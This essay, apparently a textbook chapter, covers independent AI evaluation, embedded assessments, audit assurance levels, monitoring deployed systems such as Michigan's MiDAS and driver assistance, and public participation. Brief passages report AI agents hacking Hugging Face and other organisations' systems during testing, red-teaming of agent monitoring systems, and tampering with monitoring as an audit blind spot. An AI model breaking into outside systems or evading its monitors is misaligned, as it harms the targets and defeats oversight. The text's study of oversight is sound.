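An evaluator can also depend on others for computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs.

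The researchers searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025 and found twelve with enough public documentation to study. Three of the researchers each coded every project independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
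| Outsiders, or both together | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in the other two |
| An African team | Outsiders, or the project used none | 5 | Partial in the three that ran models |
| An African team | The same team, wholly or partly | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

AfroBench, one of the five projects in the middle row, tested models in 64 African languages using temporary credits from two providers. Its team chose the tests but had not secured a way to repeat them on the next generation of models. Money was not always the obstacle. A Barcelona team needed only one consumer-grade graphics card to test software for reading fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries, but the African hospitals that supplied the scans took no part in the design or analysis.

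Adan and colleagues found that design authority alone never brought more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their measure also covers teams that test their own models, such as South Africa's Lelapa AI. A high rating therefore shows that a team is independent of its suppliers, but the team may still have a stake in the result.

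To test whether poverty alone explained the pattern, the researchers classified the roles of ten national and regional institutes in three joint testing exercises held in 2024 and 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, began by labelling and analysing answers in Kiswahili. In the third exercise, which tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), it designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The reports list its staff as co-authors, but they state that the lead institute ran those tasks, and they record no model runs by Kenya in any exercise.

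Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs either, so national income does not fully explain who runs the tests. Public reports may also leave out work that participants did, and both countries may have been happy with their roles. Having one institute run everything can make results easier to compare, but the scoring in the exercise on agents shows a drawback. The automated scorers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scorers and had no documented right to rerun the tests.

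Well-funded evaluators can be in the same position. In August 2026, the American non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing. They used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI's credits and warned that this could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). Few non-profits could easily pay that much themselves, and a company that provides credits can stop providing them.

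### Evaluators inside the company

That investigation was an embedded assessment, in which a developer gives outsiders employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first such assessment at a frontier AI developer in March 2026, after an Anthropic employee initiated it.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, incident investigation | OpenAI, July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
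| Evaluators | One from METR | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from METR, one from Redwood |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days | Three weeks |
| Subject | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents | The agents' behaviour during the incident | The system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents |
| Outside the scope | The rest of the monitoring system | OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes | Changes under way at the time |
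| What came out | A public account with sensitive details removed | A public report with redactions | A 61-page report for OpenAI staff and a public account |

The incident investigation shows how much the terms matter. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that they took no payment from OpenAI. The company shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered questions during a busy period and let them extend the visit from two days to six. But the evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading.

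OpenAI asked the evaluators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The evaluators' report gives a start date of 26 June but concentrates on the same week. A narrow scope was sensible for three people with six days, but it also meant that nobody independent checked OpenAI's report on the incident, which the evaluators did not see before publication.

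*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the longer visit, in which the evaluators had access to the company's code, internal documents and the monitoring system's settings, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July, so their findings do not cover later versions. Evaluators on both three-week visits found weaknesses the companies had not known about, which suggests that this kind of access is worth having.

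In September 2026 both companies promised outside evaluators more access. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators access like an employee's, though Charnock and colleagues describe only Anthropic's commitment as ongoing. Ongoing access matters because a developer that arranges each visit separately can invite evaluators when it expects a good result, and its systems can change a great deal between visits.

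Charnock and colleagues recommend permanent teams of evaluators and detailed public reports at least every three months. They also want developers to grant evaluators' requests unless they give a specific reason for refusing. American nuclear regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Those inspectors have legal authority to be there, whereas an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave.

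### Who decides what readers learn

For the incident investigation, OpenAI agreed that the evaluators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The evaluators stated at the top of their report that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers can learn whether a missing passage mattered even though they can't see it.

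Amodei's narrower promise would let Anthropic redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, is still wary. She told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". She has a point about "commercially sensitive" material, because almost any serious fault in a product could hurt sales. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

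A company can also influence a report without removing anything. Wijk and colleagues disclose that OpenAI commented on their draft, and that in response they made corrections and changed some of its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of those changes may well have improved the report, but readers can't spot a softened sentence the way they can spot a redaction. Publishing the company's comments alongside the final report would let readers judge the changes for themselves.

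Some developers might want an exit clause letting them block the findings, though the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the visit. This would be better than complete secrecy. In Dye's model, firms can hide bad results because outsiders are unsure whether any results exist, and announcing the visit removes that doubt. But readers still could not tell whether the developer blocked the findings to protect a dangerous secret or its reputation. Charnock and colleagues want a guarantee that developers cannot block findings.

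Evaluators may also need to report their findings to someone with the power to act on them. METR's public account of its first visit to Anthropic describes no formal procedure for cases where the company declines to fix a problem, although Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings. Charnock and colleagues propose that a named senior employee be responsible for the response and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board. As the practice matures, they would send the worst cases to a government body.

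### Levels of assurance

The statement "independent experts examined the company" could describe experts who tested a chatbot for three weeks or experts who had access to the staff for three years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear to readers. A level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whether the conclusion is good or bad for the company, so an audit at a high level could find that the company's safeguards are very poor.

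| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly questions and answers, with some company information | We found no evidence that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, internal records, interviews across the company | We repeated the company's tests, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training of other models | $1 million or more |
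| AAL-3, high | Several years; full internals and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, inspections at short notice, checks on the hardware | The company kept to the agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

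The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

METR's three-week visits don't exactly match any level of the scheme. The evaluators talked to staff and saw working systems, which is closer to AAL-2, but they had only weeks and looked at one part of the company. The permanent team Anthropic has promised could have the time that AAL-3 requires, but AAL-3 also requires authority to examine any system or decision, and payment from someone other than the company.

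### When there is not enough evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is an article on the September promises from Brookings, an American research institute. An evaluator can spend weeks inside a company and still not learn enough to answer the question that matters. If the only permitted findings are "pass" and "fail", a company can improve its chances of passing by showing the evaluator less.

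Suppose that half of all companies have a serious fault in their monitoring. An evaluator with full access finds such a fault 90% of the time, while one with only questions and answers finds it 20% of the time. If the evaluator with full access finds nothing, the chance that the company has the fault drops from 50% to 9%:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%

If the evaluator with limited access finds nothing, the chance drops only to 44%:

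(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44%

Both evaluators could truthfully write "we found no fault", but the second has learned almost nothing, so its honest finding would be "not enough evidence to judge". Financial auditors can already decline to give an opinion on a company's accounts when they cannot get the evidence they need.

If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume that the missing evidence would have counted against the company (an "adverse inference"). This would be unfair to a company with a good reason for refusing, such as a legal duty to protect customers' data, so it helps if developers have to state their reasons. An evaluator could also claim there was "not enough evidence" to avoid an awkward verdict, so the report should list what was missing and who withheld it.

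### Secrets, staff time and sympathy

Developers worry that an evaluator working in their office will learn trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce this risk with company laptops, restricted permissions, escorts and limits on joining a competitor afterwards. If those limits are strict enough, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to go straight to a rival. Working on site can also be safer than working remotely, because the company doesn't have to open sensitive systems to an outside network.

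Legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. An AI company that invites evaluators may create similar evidence against itself, while a competitor that refuses them does not. This is a fair complaint about a voluntary system, but requiring every large developer to accept evaluators would remove the competitor's advantage.

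The staff time seems easier to justify. Setting up an evaluator is much like setting up a new employee, and an incident can be far more disruptive. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its model development and caused great cost and delay to its research. The burden may be greater for evaluators, because a small organisation that places two people inside one company has fewer left to test other companies' models.

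Critics have the opposite worry, that evaluators will grow too fond of the company. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than anything else, and it is hard to question people for months without getting to know them.

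Keeping evaluators out of the office would not solve this. In Moore and colleagues' laboratory experiments, advisers favoured their own side even when some had never met their clients. It may be better to have people inside the company gather evidence and colleagues who have never worked there review the findings. Evaluators could also rotate between companies, though each newcomer would need time to learn the systems. The visits so far lasted no more than three weeks, so they reveal little about how someone would judge a company after working there for two years.

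### Researchers whom nobody invited

Some researchers test a system without asking the developer. The developer doesn't choose them, set their scope or edit their reports, but it can make their work difficult. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* describes a review of seven major AI companies' policies and enforcement. Researchers need an account, which the company can restrict, and many companies block the kinds of requests that would reveal a safety problem.

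Researchers also risk being sued for breaking a contract, infringing copyright or bypassing technical controls, according to NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*. Several people who commented to the agency proposed a safe harbour, a rule that protects good-faith research from such claims. A developer can offer one by promising not to sue. To be useful, the promise should also rule out account suspensions, because a researcher who loses access mid-study may have nothing to publish.

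A developer's promise would not bind prosecutors or other companies, so full protection would need a law. The law would also have to exclude people who call an attack "research" only after being caught. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting only those who follow established good practice, which is reasonable as long as the developer alone does not decide what good practice is.

Even with complete legal protection, uninvited researchers can test only the systems they can access. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

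## Monitoring a system in use

Even an evaluator with full access and freedom to publish describes a system only as it was when tested. The city's fraud tool could legitimately pass in January and be performing badly by December, and the city will find out only if somebody is still measuring its performance.

### Why a test goes out of date

A system's accuracy can change when the people it handles change, even if the software stays the same. In its first year, the tool caught 300 of the 600 wrong claims and wrongly flagged 700 of the 9,400 correct ones, or 7.4%. Suppose a factory closes and 5,000 more people apply, all with correct claims. If the tool wrongly flags the new claims at the same rate, it will flag about 1,070 correct claims in total, and the share of its flags that are right will fall from 30% to 22%.

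The software often changes too. *Data Patching* (2026) points out that auditors need a definite object to examine, and an update replaces it with a different one. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI laboratories average about two months between model releases. They want a finding to cover only the version, setting and use that the evaluator examined. A vendor that builds its tool on another company's model may not control when that model changes.

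People also adapt to the system, which a trial on last year's claims can't show. Claimants who cheat may learn which answers lead to a check. A caseworker who has seen the tool be right for months may stop reading the files carefully, while one who has seen too many false alarms may dismiss correct flags.

### Who holds the records

Monitoring needs both the developer's technical records and the deployer's data on outcomes. If the share of correct flags drops in March, the city can see that, but it may not know that the vendor changed a setting in February. Kalkar and colleagues point out that often nobody collects the data on outcomes.

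When an agency has kept good records, outsiders can use them to audit its system. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency's system, uses five years of real decisions to track disparities between groups over time. Such audits of working systems are rare. Research on Germany's employment service, for example, used the agency's data to evaluate models that the agency had not put into use.

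### Errors that nobody sees

Suppose that in its third year the city's tool again flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, but officers find only 200 wrong ones, down from 300. The agency could announce that fraud has fallen by a third, and the vendor could take credit for deterring it, but cheats may instead have learned to get past the tool. The agency's records fit all of these explanations, because officers check only flagged claims and any wrong claim the tool misses is recorded as correct.

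To find out, the city draws 300 of the 9,000 unflagged claims at random, and officers find 15 wrong ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims checked | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 |
| Wrong claims found | 200 | 15 | 215 |
| Wrong claims, estimated | 200 | 450 | 650 |

The estimate for the unflagged claims assumes that the sample is typical of the rest:

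Missed claims = 9,000 × 15/300 = 450

Share caught = 200 / (200 + 450) = 31%

With a sample of 300, the true share of wrong claims among those the tool passed could be from about 3% to 8%. The tool therefore catches somewhere between 22% and 43% of wrong claims, down from half in its first year. The city would need a larger sample to know whether fraud has risen or fallen.

The officers should not know which claims come from the random sample. If they know that the tool has already passed a claim, they may check it less carefully and miss errors.

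At €200 a check, the sample costs €60,000 and recovers €15,000. It also puts 285 honest households through a check, though the city could spare them the three-week wait by paying first and checking afterwards. If the budget is fixed, the city could make room for the sample by checking 300 fewer flagged claims, and accept finding about 45 fewer wrong claims that year. Without random checks, the problem can get worse over time. If the vendor retrains the tool only on checked claims, a kind of fraud the tool never flags will never enter the training data, and the next version will probably miss it too.

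Outcomes are missing in other fields for different reasons. An employer doesn't learn how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job. If a hospital alarm leads to early treatment that prevents the predicted illness, the alarm may look false. Random checks are not always acceptable, either, since few people would want a court to release high-risk defendants at random to see how many reoffend.

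The welfare agency can order a random check of claims because it directs the officers. A city council, or a public auditor with the right powers, can require one. The vendor can do neither, and it has little reason to ask for a check, because a figure of 31% would come up when the contract was due for renewal. The agency's managers may also be reluctant, since they would spend €60,000 to discover about €450,000 of losses that do not appear in their accounts. Some public bodies do run such checks routinely, including DWP, which bases its national estimates of fraud and error on random samples of claims.

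### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had the opposite problem, because its system accused far too many people. Government Technology reports that the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issued fraud findings without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and went back over cases from as early as 2007. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) counts 53,633 flagged cases, while Gilman's law journal article puts the number of people accused at more than 40,000. The state reviewed some of the cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings in them were wrong.

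The 93% seems to apply to cases that MiDAS decided alone, for which the agency has acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations. Staff had some involvement in about 28,000 other cases. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5%. If the rest of the 28,000 went the same way, about two-thirds of all the accusations were wrong. That is still a dreadful record, but the lower reversal rate in cases involving staff suggests that human involvement did some good.

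A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was innocent. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, which was poor evidence of cheating. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the eight without work. After the US Department of Labor disallowed this method, the agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often failed to supply them, so some people who had cheated may also have had their cases reversed.

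The state auditor's review in February 2016 found that fraud findings survived only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), which presents this as a 92% error rate. But that rate covers only people who appealed. The auditor later found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. Their cases would have counted as undisputed fraud however weak the evidence was.

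The agency had one warning sign in its own records. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals of all kinds rose to more than 26,000 in April 2015. The agency stopped the automatic findings four months later.

In its reply to a later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that MiDAS's programming also kept staff from making fraud findings on some claims for pandemic aid, even when claimants had submitted false documents about their eligibility. Nor could fraud penalties be added to the related overpayments. Monitoring only for false accusations would have missed this problem.

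Auditors had trouble checking the system because the agency that deployed it nominally held the outcome data but needed the developer's help to access it. Kalkar and colleagues summarise an account by Escher, Banovic and Green (2026), in which the agency relied on developers from its contractor, FAST Enterprises, to handle data requests. When the state's Office of the Auditor General asked for data, the agency failed to provide it in a credible, complete and timely form, which impeded later audits.

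People who sue over automated decisions face a similar obstacle. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that many such claims fail before trial because claimants must already have some evidence to persuade a court to order access to more. The paper proposes that courts weigh the benefit of access against the risk to the company. The company could offer an equally useful alternative, but it could not refuse access with only a general claim of confidentiality.

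Michigan has hired Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). A new contractor will not solve the problem unless the state supervises the contract better. WZMQ 19's *Michigan lawmakers debate competing fixes after audit finds major gaps* describes a state audit of 276 IT contracts worth about $6.6 billion. Nearly a quarter of the sampled contracts had no monitoring reports, and about half of the contract managers had not completed the required training.

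### Driver assistance and driverless cars

With cars, the developer often holds the outcome data as well as the technical records, because the vehicles send data back to the company. Tesla sells driver assistance systems called Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a driver must supervise. Since 2018 it has published the average miles driven per crash with its system engaged, alongside an average for all American driving.

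That comparison can make the system look safer than it is, even if every crash is counted, because people use driver assistance more on some roads than on others. Suppose that human drivers crash once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles on other roads. If they drive equally far on both, they average 800,000 miles per crash. A system that is as safe as they are on each type of road, but does 90% of its driving on motorways, would average about 1.5 million miles per crash and look almost twice as safe. The driver also prevents some crashes by taking over, so the figure measures the system and driver together.

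Tesla may not know about every crash, either. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags go off in only about 18% of the crashes that police record.

Waymo runs taxis with no driver and publishes more detail. It releases its mileage and crash data by city and compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same places, so differences between roads distort the comparison much less. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, its researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark, which the company chose itself. The mileage was also too small to compare death rates reliably, since American drivers average fewer than one fatal crash over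 that distance.

Insurance records provide a partial check. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo reported in 2024 that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles, though Waymo staff helped write the study. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reported the same year that it found little evidence that partial automation, a form of driver assistance, prevents crashes. It studied BMW and Nissan cars, so its findings are only indirect evidence about Tesla.

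NHTSA has required companies to report crashes under a standing order since 2021. The version that took effect in June 2025 covers crashes in which the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones. They report many minor crashes of driverless cars monthly, but don't have to report minor crashes involving driver assistance. The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their systems drive, so the public can count crashes from official data but needs the company's own mileage figures to calculate a crash rate.

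These reports still reveal crashes that a company might not publicise. In July 2026, Tesla filed four more reports on its automated driving system, including one about a collision that happened while a remote operator was controlling the car (Walford, 2026, in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*). But companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, and the Dutch approval file is also sealed. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths and again found redactions in the federal records. A system that was engaged during a crash did not necessarily cause it, and readers would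 need the missing passages to judge whether it did.

A crash count also leaves out harm without a crash, such as when a driverless car blocks an ambulance. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A regulator that hears about several companies can notice a pattern when each company sees only a few odd incidents. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the US government is drafting safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road.

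### EU duties after sale

The EU's AI Act divides the monitoring of high-risk systems between developer and deployer. The developer must have a monitoring plan and must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. The deployer must monitor how the system operates and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use.

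The developer must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer normally has 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for the most widespread breaches or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the main duties for high-risk systems have been postponed, these rules should have little effect in hiring, welfare and the other listed areas before December 2027. Developers of the most capable general models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

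The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that looks harder for incidents may have more to report. A large number of false fraud accusations, like Michigan's, might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but each one looks like an ordinary mistake until someone counts them. The Act does not require the city to sample the claims its tool passed, so a plan that covered only the flagged claims might comply, even though it would miss the same 450 wrong claims.

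### When the deployer makes a good watchdog

A deployer has good reason to look for errors that harm it and that it can see. A poor sepsis alarm wastes nurses' time on false alerts, and the patients it misses become sicker in the hospital's own beds. The invented city has less reason to look for errors. It will probably notice useless checks because it pays for them, but the harm of a three-week wait falls on the honest claimant.

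Michigan could make money from false fraud accusations. Penalties and interest from people accused of fraud went into a fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. MiDAS may not explain all the growth, since the 2011 figure predates it, and these figures don't show that officials kept the system running for the money. But payments from wrongly accused people would have counted as income, which gave the agency little financial reason to look for its own mistakes.

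A deployer that has publicly defended an expensive purchase may want good news as much as the developer does. Waymo has no separate deployer, since it builds the system, runs the taxis and reports the results itself. Even so, a deployer can correct itself. Michigan's agency ended the automatic findings, reviewed old cases and published an embarrassing reversal rate, though a member of Congress had been demanding a full review.

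The city could deal with much of this before it signs a contract. The contract could require the vendor to log every change to the tool and give the agency and the city's auditor direct access to the data. The agency's officers would still check the claims, because they know how, but the auditor would draw the random sample each year and publish the result.

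## What say affected people have

An honest claimant who waits three weeks for rent money knows about the harm at once, but the city may never record it. The kind of "participation" the city offers determines what the claimant can do about it, because the word covers at least four different powers.

| Power | What affected people can do | What the organisation must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give their views before a decision | Listen, and perhaps give reasons |
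| Setting the criterion | Help choose the purpose, measure or threshold | Build and test the system against that choice |
| Reporting | Point out that the system has failed in a particular case | Investigate, reply and correct any error |
| Stopping | Suspend the system or end its use | Comply |

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) adapts Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation up to citizen control. Consultation is only the fourth of its eight rungs, but an organisation that stops there can still truthfully claim to have involved the public.

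People usually give three reasons for involving those affected, and each supports a different power. The first is that affected people know things developers may not. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* (2023) argues that the data scientists who build AI systems often lack the context to understand how their design choices affect people. But if knowledge were the only reason, an organisation could gather it through consultation and reports, then decide alone. The second reason is that affected people bear the harm. An agency that saves money on a tool while claimants suffer from its mistakes has a weak incentive to fix them, so claimants need a way to make the agency respond or stop using the tool. The third is that people have a right to a say in rules that bind them. This supports giving them a share in deciding what counts as success, even if the experts already know every relevant fact.

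### Advice that a city could ignore

In late 2021 Amsterdam presented its welfare model, Smart Check, to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site that publishes research about the city, staff explained the model's purpose, data and bias tests, then left the Council to deliberate.

In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. It considered treating a person's year of birth as a sign of fraud to be discriminatory, and it objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables and continued the project. By then the Council had stopped engaging with it, and *Power to the People?* (2022) would count that withdrawal as a form of participation.

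The manager of the pilot told the Pulitzer Center reporters that the full Council was never going to support the idea because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. Council member Anke van der Vliet agreed that they had distrusted it from the start. A city can learn little about the details of a design from such predictable opposition, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. The main change the Council won was the removal of variables, which did not prevent bias. The model in the pilot did not use gender, nationality or age, yet it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The reporters also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not tested for.

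openresearch.amsterdam reports that the pilot model appeared to beat the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the journalists, who obtained data on its results, found no such improvement. Both report that the project ended because the city could not rule out discrimination. The official in charge stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the elected city council backed the decision the following April.

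The dates support a weaker claim than the same site's, which credits citizen participation with a "crucial role". The Council's warning came 20 months before the official's decision, and the city acted on it only after its own data was disappointing. The official later said that other parties would rightly have criticised a pilot that showed enormous bias. The Council's opposition may have led him to expect that criticism, but the published accounts don't establish this.

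The Council's fifteen members could not speak for all of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, or for the new applicants Smart Check screened, some of whom had never received benefits. But they were much closer to these people than the data team was. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city promised to determine after the pilot "whether this way of working is better for Amsterdam citizens", but it both set that question and answered it. The city estimates that it spent about €535,000 on Smart Check. Van der Vliet and other advocates would have started with different problems: living costs that rise faster than benefits, constant demands for paperwork and officials' distrust.

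### When an AI company asks the public

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to compare answers to sensitive requests. Each participant saw five to 20 requests, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A separate OpenAI model then ranked the same answers by following the Model Spec.

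People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. If that figure is based on pairs of answers, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model used these disagreements to propose changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

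OpenAI chose the requests, wrote the procedure that turned rankings into proposals, measured the agreement with its own model and decided what to change. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It acknowledges most of these limits and has published the data, so outsiders can look for other conclusions. It also had a fair reason not to adopt every popular change, since someone who judges one political answer at a time cannot see what would happen if a million people used the model for targeted persuasion. But OpenAI can use the same reasoning to overrule the public when they disagree, and it says it is least likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules.

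In an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles, and researchers trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) reported that this model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on language and mathematics. The public's choices changed a model's behaviour, but Anthropic still decided what to do with that model, and the participants could not make the company release it.

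Consultation can also wear people out. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when organisations keep asking for views and nothing visible follows. Before agreeing to take part, people could reasonably ask which decisions are still open, who will make them, and when they will hear what changed.

### Writing the criterion: a food charity in Pittsburgh

The charity 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and other organisations. Its dispatchers chose which organisation got each donation. On busy days they often chose whichever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to help, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against driving distance.

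Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI* (2019), let the people involved settle that balance. Over a year, 23 participants (staff, donors, volunteers and employees of the recipient organisations) worked on the criterion in several steps:

1. Each participant compared pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in features such as distance, local poverty and the time since the last donation. Software learned a personal model from these choices.
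2. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten preferred the learned model and five the rules they had written.
3. For every donation, each person's model ranked all the eligible recipients.
4. The system combined the rankings by the Borda rule. With *m* recipients, first place earns *m* − 1 points, second place *m* − 2, and last place none.
5. A dispatcher saw the top 12 and made the final choice.

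Participants thought votes should depend on people's roles. On average they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Suppose the groups rank three possible recipients, A, B and C, as follows.

| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A | B | C |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | B | C | A |
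| Volunteers | 19 | B | A | C |
| Donors | 11 | A | B | C |

A = 46×2 + 19×1 + 11×2 = 133

B = 46×1 + 24×2 + 19×2 + 11×1 = 143

C = 24×1 = 24

B wins because nobody ranks it last, even though groups with 57% of the votes put A first. When people disagree, the rule favours options that most of them can accept. That worked here because the participants broadly shared the same aims and differed mainly in emphasis. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method on a polarised group.

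The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations, compared with about 5% under the dispatchers. The typical donation went to a poorer area (a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%) and travelled slightly less far (5.5 miles instead of 6.15).

These results show that a criterion written by the participants can work, but not that participation caused the improvement. The comparison was with busy dispatchers, and any sensible algorithm might have beaten them. Choosing recipients at random spread donations even more evenly. The researchers had the staff's personal models, so they could have measured what the other groups contributed by running those models alone on the same donations and comparing the result with the full vote.

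The volunteers' models showed the staff that many volunteers gave the recipients' needs as much weight as short drives. The staff had assumed that short drives mattered most to volunteers, and one staff member suspected that the charity had mostly been hearing from the people who complained.

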